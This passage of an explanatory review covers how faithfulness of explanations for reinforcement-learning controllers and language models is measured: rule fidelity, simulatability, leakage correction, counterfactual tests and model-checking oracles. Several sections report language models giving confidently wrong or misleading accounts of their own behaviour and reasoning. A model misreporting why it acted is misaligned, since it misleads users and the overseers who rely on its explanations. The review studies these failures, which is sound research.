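For each action, the software adds up the weights of the conditions that the state satisfies, then picks the action with the highest total. The choice of weight can change which action it picks. Suppose "the vehicle ahead is close" holds in 100 steps of the first day's braking log, and the car braked in 40 of them and continued in 60. Under w₁ the software picks "brake", because 40/220 is more than 60/780. Under w₂ it picks "continue", because 60% is more than 40%. So w₁ favours rare actions. Of the four weights, w₁ had the lowest average accuracy,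 60.3%, and w₂ had the highest, 68.3%.

If a state satisfies no condition, the software uses the closest one. This is sensible if the rules are meant to run a controller, but it can hide gaps in the explanation, because the accuracy score then includes guesses about states the explanation doesn't cover. The score is useful only alongside the share of such states.

The baseline was Autonomous Policy Explanation, a method from *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) that lets robots answer questions from the people working with them. It converts each feature into true-or-false predicates, then simplifies logical formulas to describe every state in which the policy took a given action. The computation grows exponentially with the number of predicates. The method also fails when an action occurs under every combination of feature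 categories, because the simplification then leaves no condition to report.

These were the average results with two categories per feature:

| Environment | Method | Accuracy | F1 | States no rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Clustering | 73.2% | 72.3% | 1.7% |
| Lunar Lander | Autonomous Policy Explanation | 42.8% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | Clustering | 41.4% | 28.9% | 17.2% |
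| Mountain Car | Clustering | 75.1% | 54.0% | 1.5% |
| Antenna tilt | Autonomous Policy Explanation | 72.0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Antenna tilt | Clustering | 72.6% | 52.4% | 3.1% |

Autonomous Policy Explanation, the older method, produced no explanations for Cart-Pole or Mountain Car. Where both methods produced explanations, those from clustering were no more faithful. The main advantage of clustering was that it always produced an explanation.

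Lunar Lander has four actions, so 41% to 43% is better than picking at random. But Terra and colleagues don't report how often the policy took its most common action, so readers can't tell whether the explanations do better than always picking that action.

The Mountain Car results show why accuracy should be read alongside recall. With the better settings and two categories, accuracy was 87.9%, but recall was only 62.7%. The recall figure appears to be an average over the game's three actions, and it would be just under two-thirds if the rules almost never picked one of them. With five categories, both measures rose to 91.6%, a much larger gain for recall than for accuracy. Adjusting the thresholds further raised accuracy to 93.7%.

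All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the software derived the rules from the same log that it used to grade them. A fairer test would grade the rules on episodes that the software hadn't used to derive them.

### What "low" and "high" leave out

Part of the improvement on Mountain Car comes from the finer categories themselves. Suppose a tester describes the braking controller's state with two categories per feature, calling a distance below 30 m "low" and a closing speed below 10 m/s "low". With a vehicle 20 m ahead, the car brakes at a closing speed of 8 m/s and continues at 4 m/s, but both states are described as "distance low, closing speed low". Any rule written in these categories therefore gets at least one of the two states wrong.

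The best accuracy that any rule can reach with a given set of categories is

(1/N) Σ_c max_a N_ca,

where c now runs over the distinct combinations of categories. In other words, the rule can do no better than pick the commonest action in each combination. If the policy braked in 60 of 100 steps with one combination and continued in 40, those 40 are lost whatever the explanation was. This can condemn a perfectly accurate explanation. "The gap was 2.5 seconds, below the 3-second threshold" loses its content once the tester translates it into "distance low, closing speed low". It is worth computing this ceiling before blaming a low score on the explainer.

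Using more categories raises the highest F1 the rules can reach but makes the explanation longer. Averaged over the four environments, going from two categories to six raised F1 from 59.1% to 75.1% and cut the number of duplicated conditions from 2.9 to 0.6. The number of conditions rose from 14.8 to 21.3, and each can mention several features, which is a lot for an operator to remember. With seven categories, F1 fell slightly. With enough categories, every logged state would have its own combination, and the rules would just repeat the log.

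### Putting the rules in control

Terra and colleagues also ran the rules in place of the policy and measured the reward. On Cart-Pole, the rules agreed with the policy about 73% of the time but kept the pole up for only 17% of the longest time recorded. A single wrong push at a critical moment can bring the pole down, but it lowers the agreement rate no more than a harmless one does. On Mountain Car, the rules did get the car to the top in some episodes.

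In the antenna network, the rules that imitated the policy best earned less than the ones that imitated it worst.

| Controller | Accuracy | Average reward per step (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, two categories | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Autonomous Policy Explanation | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Clustering, six categories | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Clustering, six categories, adjusted for F1 | 80.2% | 0.505 |
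| The policy itself | – | 0.554 |

The differences in reward are small, and the order could partly be due to chance. But Mountain Car has a similar mismatch. Rules with two categories agreed with the policy less often than rules with six (87.9% against 90.5%), yet used less of the time limit on average (about 70% against 82%).

Reward is useful to an operator who wants to replace a neural network with readable rules, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because rules that faithfully copy a bad policy should also earn low reward.

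### When a language model writes the text

Terra and colleagues' paper uses a language model only to interpret the user's question, although its abstract describes the explanations as the product of a language model and a clustering technique. When a user asks "When will you uptilt?", a version of DeepSeek-R1 writes a database query that retrieves the relevant steps. The clustering software summarises those steps, and a fixed template puts the conditions into words.

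Terra and colleagues also tried using language models (two DeepSeek models and Mixtral-8x7B) to write explanations. The models left out some of the information and made errors in the rest. The paper gives no figures for these failures, so its accuracy scores are evidence only about templates. Scoring a language model's own prose in this way would also require a parser, whose mistakes could lower the score.

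SySLLM, the system in *From Actions to Words*, uses a language model to summarise a whole policy rather than explain a single action. The software runs the policy, usually for 50 episodes, and fixed rules turn every observation and action into text, such as "move forward". GPT-4 Turbo receives this text with a description of the task and writes a summary. If the log is too long for one prompt, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises the summaries.

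The software generates several candidate summaries and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the summaries by their distance from the average and picks one from the middle of the ranking, as a compromise between general and specific statements. This step compares the summaries only with each other, so it does not remove an error that most of them share.

To assess faithfulness, the researchers recruited six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. Each watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split the summaries into single claims and matched them, giving half a point for a partial match. Recall, the share of the experts' claims that the model's summary included, averaged 0.840. Precision, the share of the model's claims that the experts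 had made themselves or accepted when they saw them, averaged 0.839. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent crossing a walled grid "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

These scores are good evidence that the summaries describe visible behaviour well, but weaker evidence that they give the right reasons, because the experts also had to guess reasons from what they saw. An expert who watched a video of the braking car might well write that it brakes for pedestrians, and a language model that wrote the same would get full marks whether or not that was the real reason.

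In a larger study with 192 members of the public, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments, but this preference is also evidence only of plausibility. One participant liked that the summary explained why the agent made apparently random turns. When participants had to pick out the described agent from three videos, those with the written summary did not do significantly better than those with the selected moments.

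*From Actions to Words* also compares some claims with performance figures, which is a looser check than comparing them with actions. It pairs the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door with the agent's success rate of 93%, but an agent could succeed that often in many other ways. It pairs another claim, that an agent "jumps gap consistently", with a success rate of 100%, although jumping isn't one of the available actions. The phrase may loosely describe an agent walking through a gap in the lava.

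Many of these claims would be easy to test against the log. One summary describes an agent that moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns, following the wall on its right. A tester could write that as a rule and count how often the agent's recorded turns match it. Neither *From Actions to Words* nor the earlier version of the work reports such a count.

The earlier version, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), prints one summary in full, and it contains errors that can be found by checking the researchers' own records. The summary describes the agent's behaviour "across 70 episodes", but the log had 50. The prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode. The summary also states that the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. In fact, this agent could see every cell in front of it, however far away, so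 it would have to turn round to find a hidden key. The prompt had asked the model to work out the field of vision, and its answer was reasonable but wrong. The log recorded distances in tiles, so a tester could have looked for steps in which the agent headed straight for a key on the far side of the grid.

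## Testing whether the explanation predicts the policy's next actions

To measure rule fidelity on a log, a tester has to turn the explanation into a rule. A tester can instead give the explanation to a reader, describe a new situation, and ask what the controller will do. If the car really brakes for pedestrians, someone who has read "because of the pedestrian" should predict its actions better than someone who hasn't. Researchers call this property simulatability. The reader, usually called the predictor or simulator, can be a person or another language model.

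### Measuring the gain

The tester chooses a set of states, queries the policy in each one and keeps the actions hidden. The predictor then guesses the action in every state twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the difference in accuracy:

gain = Acc(with explanation) − Acc(without explanation).

The subtraction is important because a predictor may do well without any help. When accuracy without the explanation is already high, there is also little room for improvement, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

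normalised gain = [Acc(with) − Acc(without)] / [1 − Acc(without)].

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points and the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor. The normalised gain becomes unstable when the predictor is nearly always right without the explanation, because the denominator is close to zero.

### A hundred states for the braking controller

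Suppose the light is green in 100 test states. The braking controller continues in the 50 states where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the time gap is long. It brakes in the other 50, where the kerb is empty and the gap is below 3 seconds. A predictor who reads "because of the pedestrian" as "brake for a pedestrian, otherwise continue" gets all 100 actions wrong.

| What the predictor goes by | Pedestrian, long gap | Short gap, no pedestrian | Correct out of 100 |
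|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only an idea of careful driving | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 |
| "Because of the pedestrian", taken literally | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| "Because of the pedestrian", plus an idea of careful driving | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 |
| "Because the gap was below 3 seconds", taken literally | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 |

The true explanation gains 50 points. The false one loses 50 points if the predictor takes it literally, but loses nothing if the predictor expects any reasonable driving policy to brake when the gap is short.

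If we replace these states with 50 that have both a pedestrian and a short gap and 50 that have neither, both explanations lead to 100 correct predictions. A predictor who relies only on an idea of careful driving also gets all 100 right, so every gain is zero. The false explanation can have a large gain on this set if the predictor starts with less information. Someone who sees only still photographs can't judge the closing speed, and might guess "continue" every time and get 50 right. After reading "because of the pedestrian", the same person would get all 100 right.

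The same false sentence can therefore score −50, 0 or +50, depending mainly on which states the tester picks, so a score means very little without a description of those states. Two explanations can be separated only in states where they lead to different predictions. It makes sense to list the rival explanations first, then look for such states.

### When the text gives the action away

The simplest test state is the one the explanation is about, but testing there allows leakage, where the predictor learns the action from the text without learning a reason for it. For example, "The car braked because of the pedestrian" states the action, so any text that began with "The car braked" would score equally well.

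Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They worked with models that answer questions about language, but the method applies to any policy. A predictor makes three guesses for each explanation: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the third guess is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers compute the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two results with equal weight:

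LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), with LASₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [c(x, e) − c(x)].

The sum runs over the nₖ explanations in group k, where k is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the rest. c(x, e) is 1 if the predictor is right when given both the input x and the explanation e, and 0 otherwise. c(x) is defined the same way for the input alone.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. In that group, the predictor is right 54 times from the state alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 40 percentage points (from 60% to 100%). In the other ten cases, it is right five times either way. The uncorrected gain is 36 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 + 0)/2, or 20 points.

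Hase and colleagues stress that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one of their datasets and 97% in the other. When so many explanations leak, the correction is somewhat fragile, because half of the score depends on the small non-leaking group. In the example, one changed prediction among the ten non-leaking explanations would move LAS by 5 points. The correction also only reduces the effect of leakage, since explanations in the leaking group can still raise accuracy just by naming the action.

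A tester can avoid much of the problem by asking about a different state from the one explained or by hiding the action from the explainer. Researchers have tried both with controllers.

### Explanations built from a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked predictors for the agent's next action. Their main task was a simulated search and rescue mission on a grid of rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. The agents followed one of three strategies: Rescue prioritizes clearing rubble and treating victims, Search explores every room first, and Fixed follows a set route and ignores rubble and victims. The researchers wrote these policies by hand, so they knew the real strategy and goal behind each action.

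Their method has three steps:

1. Software trains a decision tree to imitate the policy. It uses an algorithm called DAgger, which collects states that the tree itself reaches as well as states from the policy's own runs, so that the tree also learns from situations its own mistakes lead to.
2. For the state in question, the software extracts the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action, which is a short list of conditions such as "room 3 is unexplored".
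3. A language model receives this path, a description of the task and some examples, and writes the explanation.

The path can show what the agent ignored. If an engineer walks past visible rubble and the path contains only conditions about unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two others. One gave the language model recorded pairs of states and actions instead of the path. The other gave it no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the state and action being explained. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and was then prompted to predict the agent's next action. An expert checked 20 cases for each combination, so each case accounts for 5 percentage points.

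| Strategy and situation | Tree path | Recorded pairs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Search, goal more than one step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, goal one step away | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |

In the ambiguous states, both strategies would choose the same action now but different actions next. GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was following Rescue, as most people would expect of a rescue team. This worked well when the agent was following Rescue. When the agent was following Search, GPT-4 named the right strategy in none of the 20 cases when given recorded pairs, but in 90% when given the tree path. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake as an explainer that blames the pedestrian, and examples of the agent's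 behaviour were not enough to correct it.

The 40% in the second row shows a weakness of the test, since a faithful explanation of one action may be little help in predicting the next. The explanations in that row identified the agent's strategy and goal in every case, yet they led to worse predictions of the next action than the alternatives did. An agent one step from its goal is about to choose a new goal, and the path contains only the conditions behind the current action.

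GPT-4 made its predictions from explanations it had written, so it may have relied on the tree path in its earlier prompt as much as on the explanations. The study with people avoids this problem. Twenty-nine participants watched an agent without knowing its strategy, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the tree-path method, from recorded pairs, from templates that put the path itself into sentences, or from a human expert.

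With the tree-path explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, 14.2 times as high as with explanations from recorded pairs, and 18.1 times as high as with the templates. A fourfold increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. The study found no significant difference between the tree-path explanations and the expert's. Taken at face value, the ratios also imply that people predicted less accurately with the templates or the explanations from recorded pairs than with no explanation.

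Participants didn't notice this. They preferred the tree-path explanations to the templates, but did not significantly prefer them to the explanations from recorded pairs. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Hase and Bansal (2020) had already found that people's ratings of other kinds of explanation did not predict how much those explanations helped them.

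Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false statements in the explanations and predictions. The tree path led to far fewer of them in every category, while recorded pairs sometimes led to more than providing no behavioural data. But the number of hallucinations had no significant correlation with GPT-4's prediction accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably spot hallucinations, and actual hallucinations didn't significantly lower their accuracy either. A good prediction score therefore doesn't mean that every sentence in the explanation is true. The score mostly reflects the part that bears on the next move, so a false detail about another room may not lower it.

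### Training an explainer on its readers' predictions

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used predictability as a training signal. Their explainer receives the recent states, actions and rewards, but not the action it has to explain, so it can't copy the answer. It writes its reasoning, and a second language model reads the situation and the reasoning and scores each possible action. The explainer earns more reward when the second model scores the policy's actual action higher. It also earns reward for each sentence that raises this score.

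The second model is only a substitute for a human reader, and its scores are noisy. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a flow model to generate the rewards. A flow model starts from random noise z₀ and moves it gradually towards a realistic sample z₁, which here is a set of scores for the possible actions. During training, the software picks a point on the straight line between the two, z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀ with t between 0 and 1, and adjusts a neural network φ to minimise the average of

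‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t | c, y)‖²,

where c is the situation and y the explanation. The network thus learns which direction to move in from any point. Different starting noise leads to different scores, much as different readers would judge the same explanation differently, and the reward is the average score for the true action. Yang and colleagues prove that the generated rewards stay within a bounded distance of human ones if the second model's errors follow the same kind of distribution as the starting noise. That is a strong assumption about a language model's mistakes.

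They tested the method on SMAC, a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II, and on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It outperformed other training methods by 1.9% to 18.2%. Using the second model's scores directly, without the flow model, lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. Human evaluators gave the full method's explanations the highest marks for accuracy, logic, usefulness for action and ease of reading.

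These results show that training can produce text from which readers recover the policy's action, but they are weaker evidence that the text gives the right reasons. An explainer that has learned to guess the action can state its guess, which is another form of leakage. In the braking example, "there is a pedestrian at the kerb, so the car will brake" would earn full reward whenever the car braked, even when it braked because of the gap. The reward depends on the action in the same state that the explanation describes, so it can't separate causes that occur together in that state. The score is also less useful as evidence once an explainer has trained on it.

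### Variants of the original state

Counterfactual simulatability tests predictions on variants of the original state. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced it for language models that explain their own answers. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, with or without the explanation. The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so repeating it in the explanation adds little.

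*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Each case was a row from a table of real data, turned into a sentence. The variants were other real rows that differed from the original in at most two features, with a mix of correct answers. Changing only one feature at a time would miss how features interact, and artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. If a variant is too different from the original, the explanation may not help predict the model's answer. For example, an explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea won't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

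Five language models served as predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalisation. But about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the variant wrong. A user who relies on one of these explanations may be confidently wrong.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported much less favourable results in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They looked for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Predictors had to say whether a given edit would substantially change the behaviour.

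The models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not help predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on tens of thousands of the investigator's explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently cited specific causes that were often wrong. Strong predictors could already do well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

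Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the favourable ones because of the tasks. A patient record has a few named fields, and an explanation can cite the ones that matter, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes of a behaviour. The researchers had also selected surprising behaviour, and their false test items were hard to dismiss because they were edits the investigator had thought promising. Training alone can't account for the difference, since the untrained explanations gave no benefit either.

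The predictor's strength matters in milder cases too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found average gains of about 30 points when the predictor was a weaker language model and 15 when it was a stronger one. They rewrote yes-or-no questions in several ways, and the method that produced the largest gains depended on the predictor. They regard variants with larger gains as a more informative test. That is reasonable for comparing test designs, but choosing variants this way and then reporting the gain would make the explanation look more helpful than it is.

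### What carries over to a separate policy

The procedure is easy to apply to controllers. A deterministic controller always gives the same action in the same state, so one query per state is enough, whereas Karvonen and colleagues needed 30 responses to measure how often a behaviour occurred. Testers should still use several predictors, including the strongest available, and report how often an explanation misleads them as well as the average gain. A controller that takes a few named measurements as input looks more like the patient records, and one that works from camera images looks more like the long conversations, but nobody has shown that results for controllers follow this pattern.

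The size of the gains does not carry over to a language model explaining a separate controller. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers attribute this to self-knowledge, which a separate explainer lacks about a braking policy. However, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage when they trained pairs of models on the same data to predict how one of them would behave. If they are right, a separate explainer with good data about the policy might do as well as a model explaining itself. Zhang and colleagues' tree paths are one way to supply that data.

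Karvonen and colleagues tested a setup close to that of a separate explainer. Two models judged posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and a user had added an opinion to each post. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 why the other model had reached its verdict. The user's opinion was conspicuous, like the pedestrian at the kerb, and Claude cited it every time, even when removing it made little or no difference to the verdict.

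Gains from a model's step-by-step reasoning are also a poor guide to how much an explanation written afterwards will help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote before answering questions about a passage raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. An explainer that describes a controller's action afterwards is more like the model explaining an answer it has already given. The earlier study by the same researchers found no such difference, so it may depend on the task.

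### Predictors that rely on common sense

A predictor can be right without using the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation removes only part of this effect. If the predictor trusts common sense more than the explanation, the test will also miss the damage a false explanation could do, as in the third row of the braking table.

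A language model may also repeat the original answer when predicting the answer to a changed question, and Hong and Roth measured how often this happens. A predictor with this tendency would predict "brake" in every variant of a state where the car braked. It would not score highly if the car brakes in half of the variants and continues in the other half.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, chose test questions on which common sense fails. They generated variants and kept those where the model under test and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor needed the model's reasoning to do well. They also rewarded models for reasoning that helped the predictor. Performance rose by 35 points when the variants removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but prediction accuracy on general variants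 rose by only 2 points. The two figures use different measures, but success with one conspicuous cause is evidently weak evidence of success with causes that nobody planted.

For a controller, this selection means looking for states where it does something a careful driver wouldn't, such as driving past a pedestrian at the kerb. These states are informative but unrepresentative, so scores on them should be reported separately from scores on ordinary driving.

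Testers can also check whether an explanation from another policy helps predictors just as much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a Llama model's reasoning raised correct predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question, not about Llama. For a driving controller, a tester could give predictors an explanation from a car that really does brake for pedestrians. If it helps them predict the car under test as much as the original explanation did, the original mostly gave them information about traffic in general and little about this controller.

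## Checking claims about the environment with an exact model

Many explanations depend on claims about the environment, such as "turning left was unsafe" or "the goal could no longer be reached." These claims describe what actions lead to, whichever policy is running. A log can't settle them because it shows only what followed the actions the controller took. Given a complete model of the environment, software can compute the true answers and grade an explainer against them. Software testers call a source of known correct answers a test oracle.

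### Computing the true answer

The tester needs a Markov decision process with all its transition probabilities, and a reachability property, which concerns the probability that the system enters a given set of states. A typical property with a time limit, from *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), is that the probability of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps is below 5%. A probabilistic model checker, a program such as Storm, computes the probability from the model and the property. The result has no sampling error because the program doesn't estimate it from sample runs.

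Three quantities cover most of the claims that explanations make:

- The state value V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is that probability if the controller takes action a first and then acts as well as possible.
- The danger D(s) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s under any policy.

V is 1 in a goal state and 0 where the goal is out of reach. D is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 where no unsafe state can follow. Elsewhere,

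Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), D(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) D(s′),

where the sums run over the possible next states s′.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a toy model of hospital treatment that is small enough to solve by hand. It has four states, which we call admitted, still ill, survived and died.

| State | Treatment | What can follow |
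|---|---|---|
| Admitted | A | still ill (0.7) or survived (0.3) |
| Admitted | B | still ill (0.4) or died (0.6) |
| Still ill | A | survived (0.8) or died (0.2) |

The calculation works backwards from the end. A patient who is still ill has only one treatment available, so V(still ill) = 0.8 and D(still ill) = 0.2. For a newly admitted patient,

Q(admitted, A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, and
Q(admitted, B) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.32.

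So V(admitted) = 0.86. The probability of death is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 after treatment A and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68 after treatment B, so D(admitted) = 0.14.

According to these numbers, the claim "Treatment B was the worse choice" is true, but "Once the doctors chose treatment B, nobody could have saved the patient" is false, because 32% of patients given treatment B survive.

Here D = 1 − V because every patient either survives or dies. If we add a third option, "wait", which leaves the patient in the admitted state, then a patient who waits forever never dies in this model. D(admitted) therefore falls to 0, while V(admitted) stays at 0.86. (When states can repeat, the equations may have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest.) Waiting now minimizes the chance of death, while treatment A maximizes the chance of survival, so "the best option" is ambiguous until the tester chooses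 one of these quantities.

### Turning explanations into questions

Gross and Spieker's 2026 paper on automated testing uses Storm as the oracle. They ask the explainer direct questions about the facts that explanations rely on, rather than grading free prose. The explainer must answer in a fixed format, and they compare its answers with Storm's results. The table groups their ten categories of question by the calculation needed to answer them.

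| Category | Claim of this kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a state satisfies a property | "The goal was still within reach" | V(s) |
| Best action, worst action, full ranking | "Turning left was the worst option" | Q(s, a) for each action |
| More promising of two states | "The left side offered a better chance" | the higher V |
| Safer of two states | "It was less risky over there" | the lower D |
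| Dead ends in a set of states | "Those tiles led nowhere" | V(s) = 0 |
| Bottlenecks: a single state, a set of states, or a choice of two | "There was no other way through" | whether the goal becomes unreachable when the state is closed off |

The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle has bottlenecks. The farmer has to take the goat across first, so every solution passes through the state where the farmer and the goat are on the far bank and the wolf and the cabbage are still at the start.

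An environment may have too many states to ask about each one, so Gross and Spieker score each candidate's difficulty and test up to 20 of the hardest per category. The score depends on the question. "Which action is best?" is hard when the top action values are close together, and questions about a property are hard near the boundary where the property stops holding. For bottlenecks, the score uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states.

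Hard questions aren't always important. In the hospital model, the two treatments differ by 0.54, so it is easy to tell which is better, but a wrong answer could kill someone. If they differed by only 0.01, the question would be hard, but naming the wrong treatment would be an error of just one percentage point.

### Results for three language models

Gross and Spieker tested three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download: Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, Gemma 4 31B, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B. A program that answered at random provided the baseline. These are the average scores on the hard cases, where 1 is perfect:

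| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Water Jug: measure out a volume in a limited number of moves | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Transporter: collect and deliver an item | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Stock Market: reach a target without going bankrupt | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
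| Job Shop: finish jobs of uncertain length by a deadline | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dam: meet demand while keeping the water level safe | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on the two classic puzzles, whose solutions are widely available online, but hardly better than chance on Job Shop. Memorization may explain part of that difference. A tester could check this by hiding the puzzles' names.

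The hardest categories were dead ends in a set of states (an average of 0.59) and worst actions (0.60). Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in all seven environments, as would a model that always gave the same answer if half the cases were dead ends. The easiest category was choosing which of two states is a bottleneck (0.72), but it was tested only on Frozen Lake and the wolf puzzle because the other environments have no bottlenecks.

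Gemma 3 1B's mean of 0.43 is below the random baseline. On randomly chosen states it scored 0.55, about the same as the baseline's 0.54. Gross and Spieker conclude that the hard cases expose a model that commits to wrong answers where guessing would do better, but they base this on very few questions.

Many of the category scores behind these averages are exactly 0 or 1. For the two question types that compare states by promise and by safety, every score in four environments (the two puzzles, Transporter and Stock Market) is 0 or 1, including all 16 scores of the random baseline. If each score came from just two either-or questions, random guessing would get one right and one wrong half the time, so the chance of all 16 baseline scores being 0 or 1 would be about 1 in 65,000. Although the budget allowed 20 states per category, each of these scores almost certainly comes from a single question.

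Each category counts equally towards an environment's average, so a single question can carry as much weight as 20. Without those cells, the mean scores on hard cases, recalculated from the rounded figures, are:

- 0.83 for Qwen3.5;
- 0.72 for Gemma 4 31B;
- 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B;
- 0.47 for random answers.

The two larger models are still clearly better than chance, but the smallest is no longer worse than chance. Its drop from random to hard cases also shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.01.

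The evidence that the difficulty scores find harder questions is also weak. Gross and Spieker compared results on hard and random cases across 220 pairs of scores. The score was lower on the hard cases in 75 pairs, higher in 61, and tied in the rest (p = 0.035). But 55 of the pairs came from a baseline that guesses at random, and, as they point out, difficulty can't affect guessing. By a count of the printed scores, that baseline accounts for 27 of the 75 pairs in which the hard cases scored lower. For the three language models alone, the hard cases scored lower in 48 pairs and higher in about 42.

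### Is passing necessary for a faithful explanation?

An explainer can be faithful without passing such tests, as the braking rule showed, although Gross and Spieker consider them necessary. The questions are also about optimal behaviour, which is a problem for trained policies because they may be far from optimal.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. The policy's inputs include each bridge's condition, from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the money left and the year. The best possible policy would never let a bridge fail, but the trained policy lets one fail with probability 3.55%. Gross measured how strongly the policy's output responds to small changes in each input. In states where only bridge 3 was in poor condition, the year and the position in the four-year budget cycle had the most influence, and the condition of bridge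 3 ranked sixth out of seven. An explainer that understood the environment perfectly might still write "the policy repaired bridge 3 because it was the most damaged", which describes how a better policy would choose.

An explainer that relies on knowledge of the environment can give the wrong reasons even for an optimal policy's actions. In the sepsis study, Gross trained a policy on a model with 717 states built from the records of about 17,000 patients. The policy's survival probability of 87.51% was the highest possible in that model. Yet its most important input in 93.4% of states was the amount of intravenous fluid given in the previous four hours. An explainer could truthfully say "This dose gave the patient the best chance of survival" and verify it from the action values, but the policy had mostly based the dose on the previous dose.

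So passing the tests isn't sufficient for any explanation, though it is necessary for those that appeal to danger or good outcomes. Giving a language model the policy's rule doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two language models on decisions made by a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions often used to run robots. The prompts contained all the necessary information, but even the larger model recovered the intended cause in only a low share of its explanations.

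### Checking claims about one policy

Model checking can also answer questions about a particular policy if the tester can query it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
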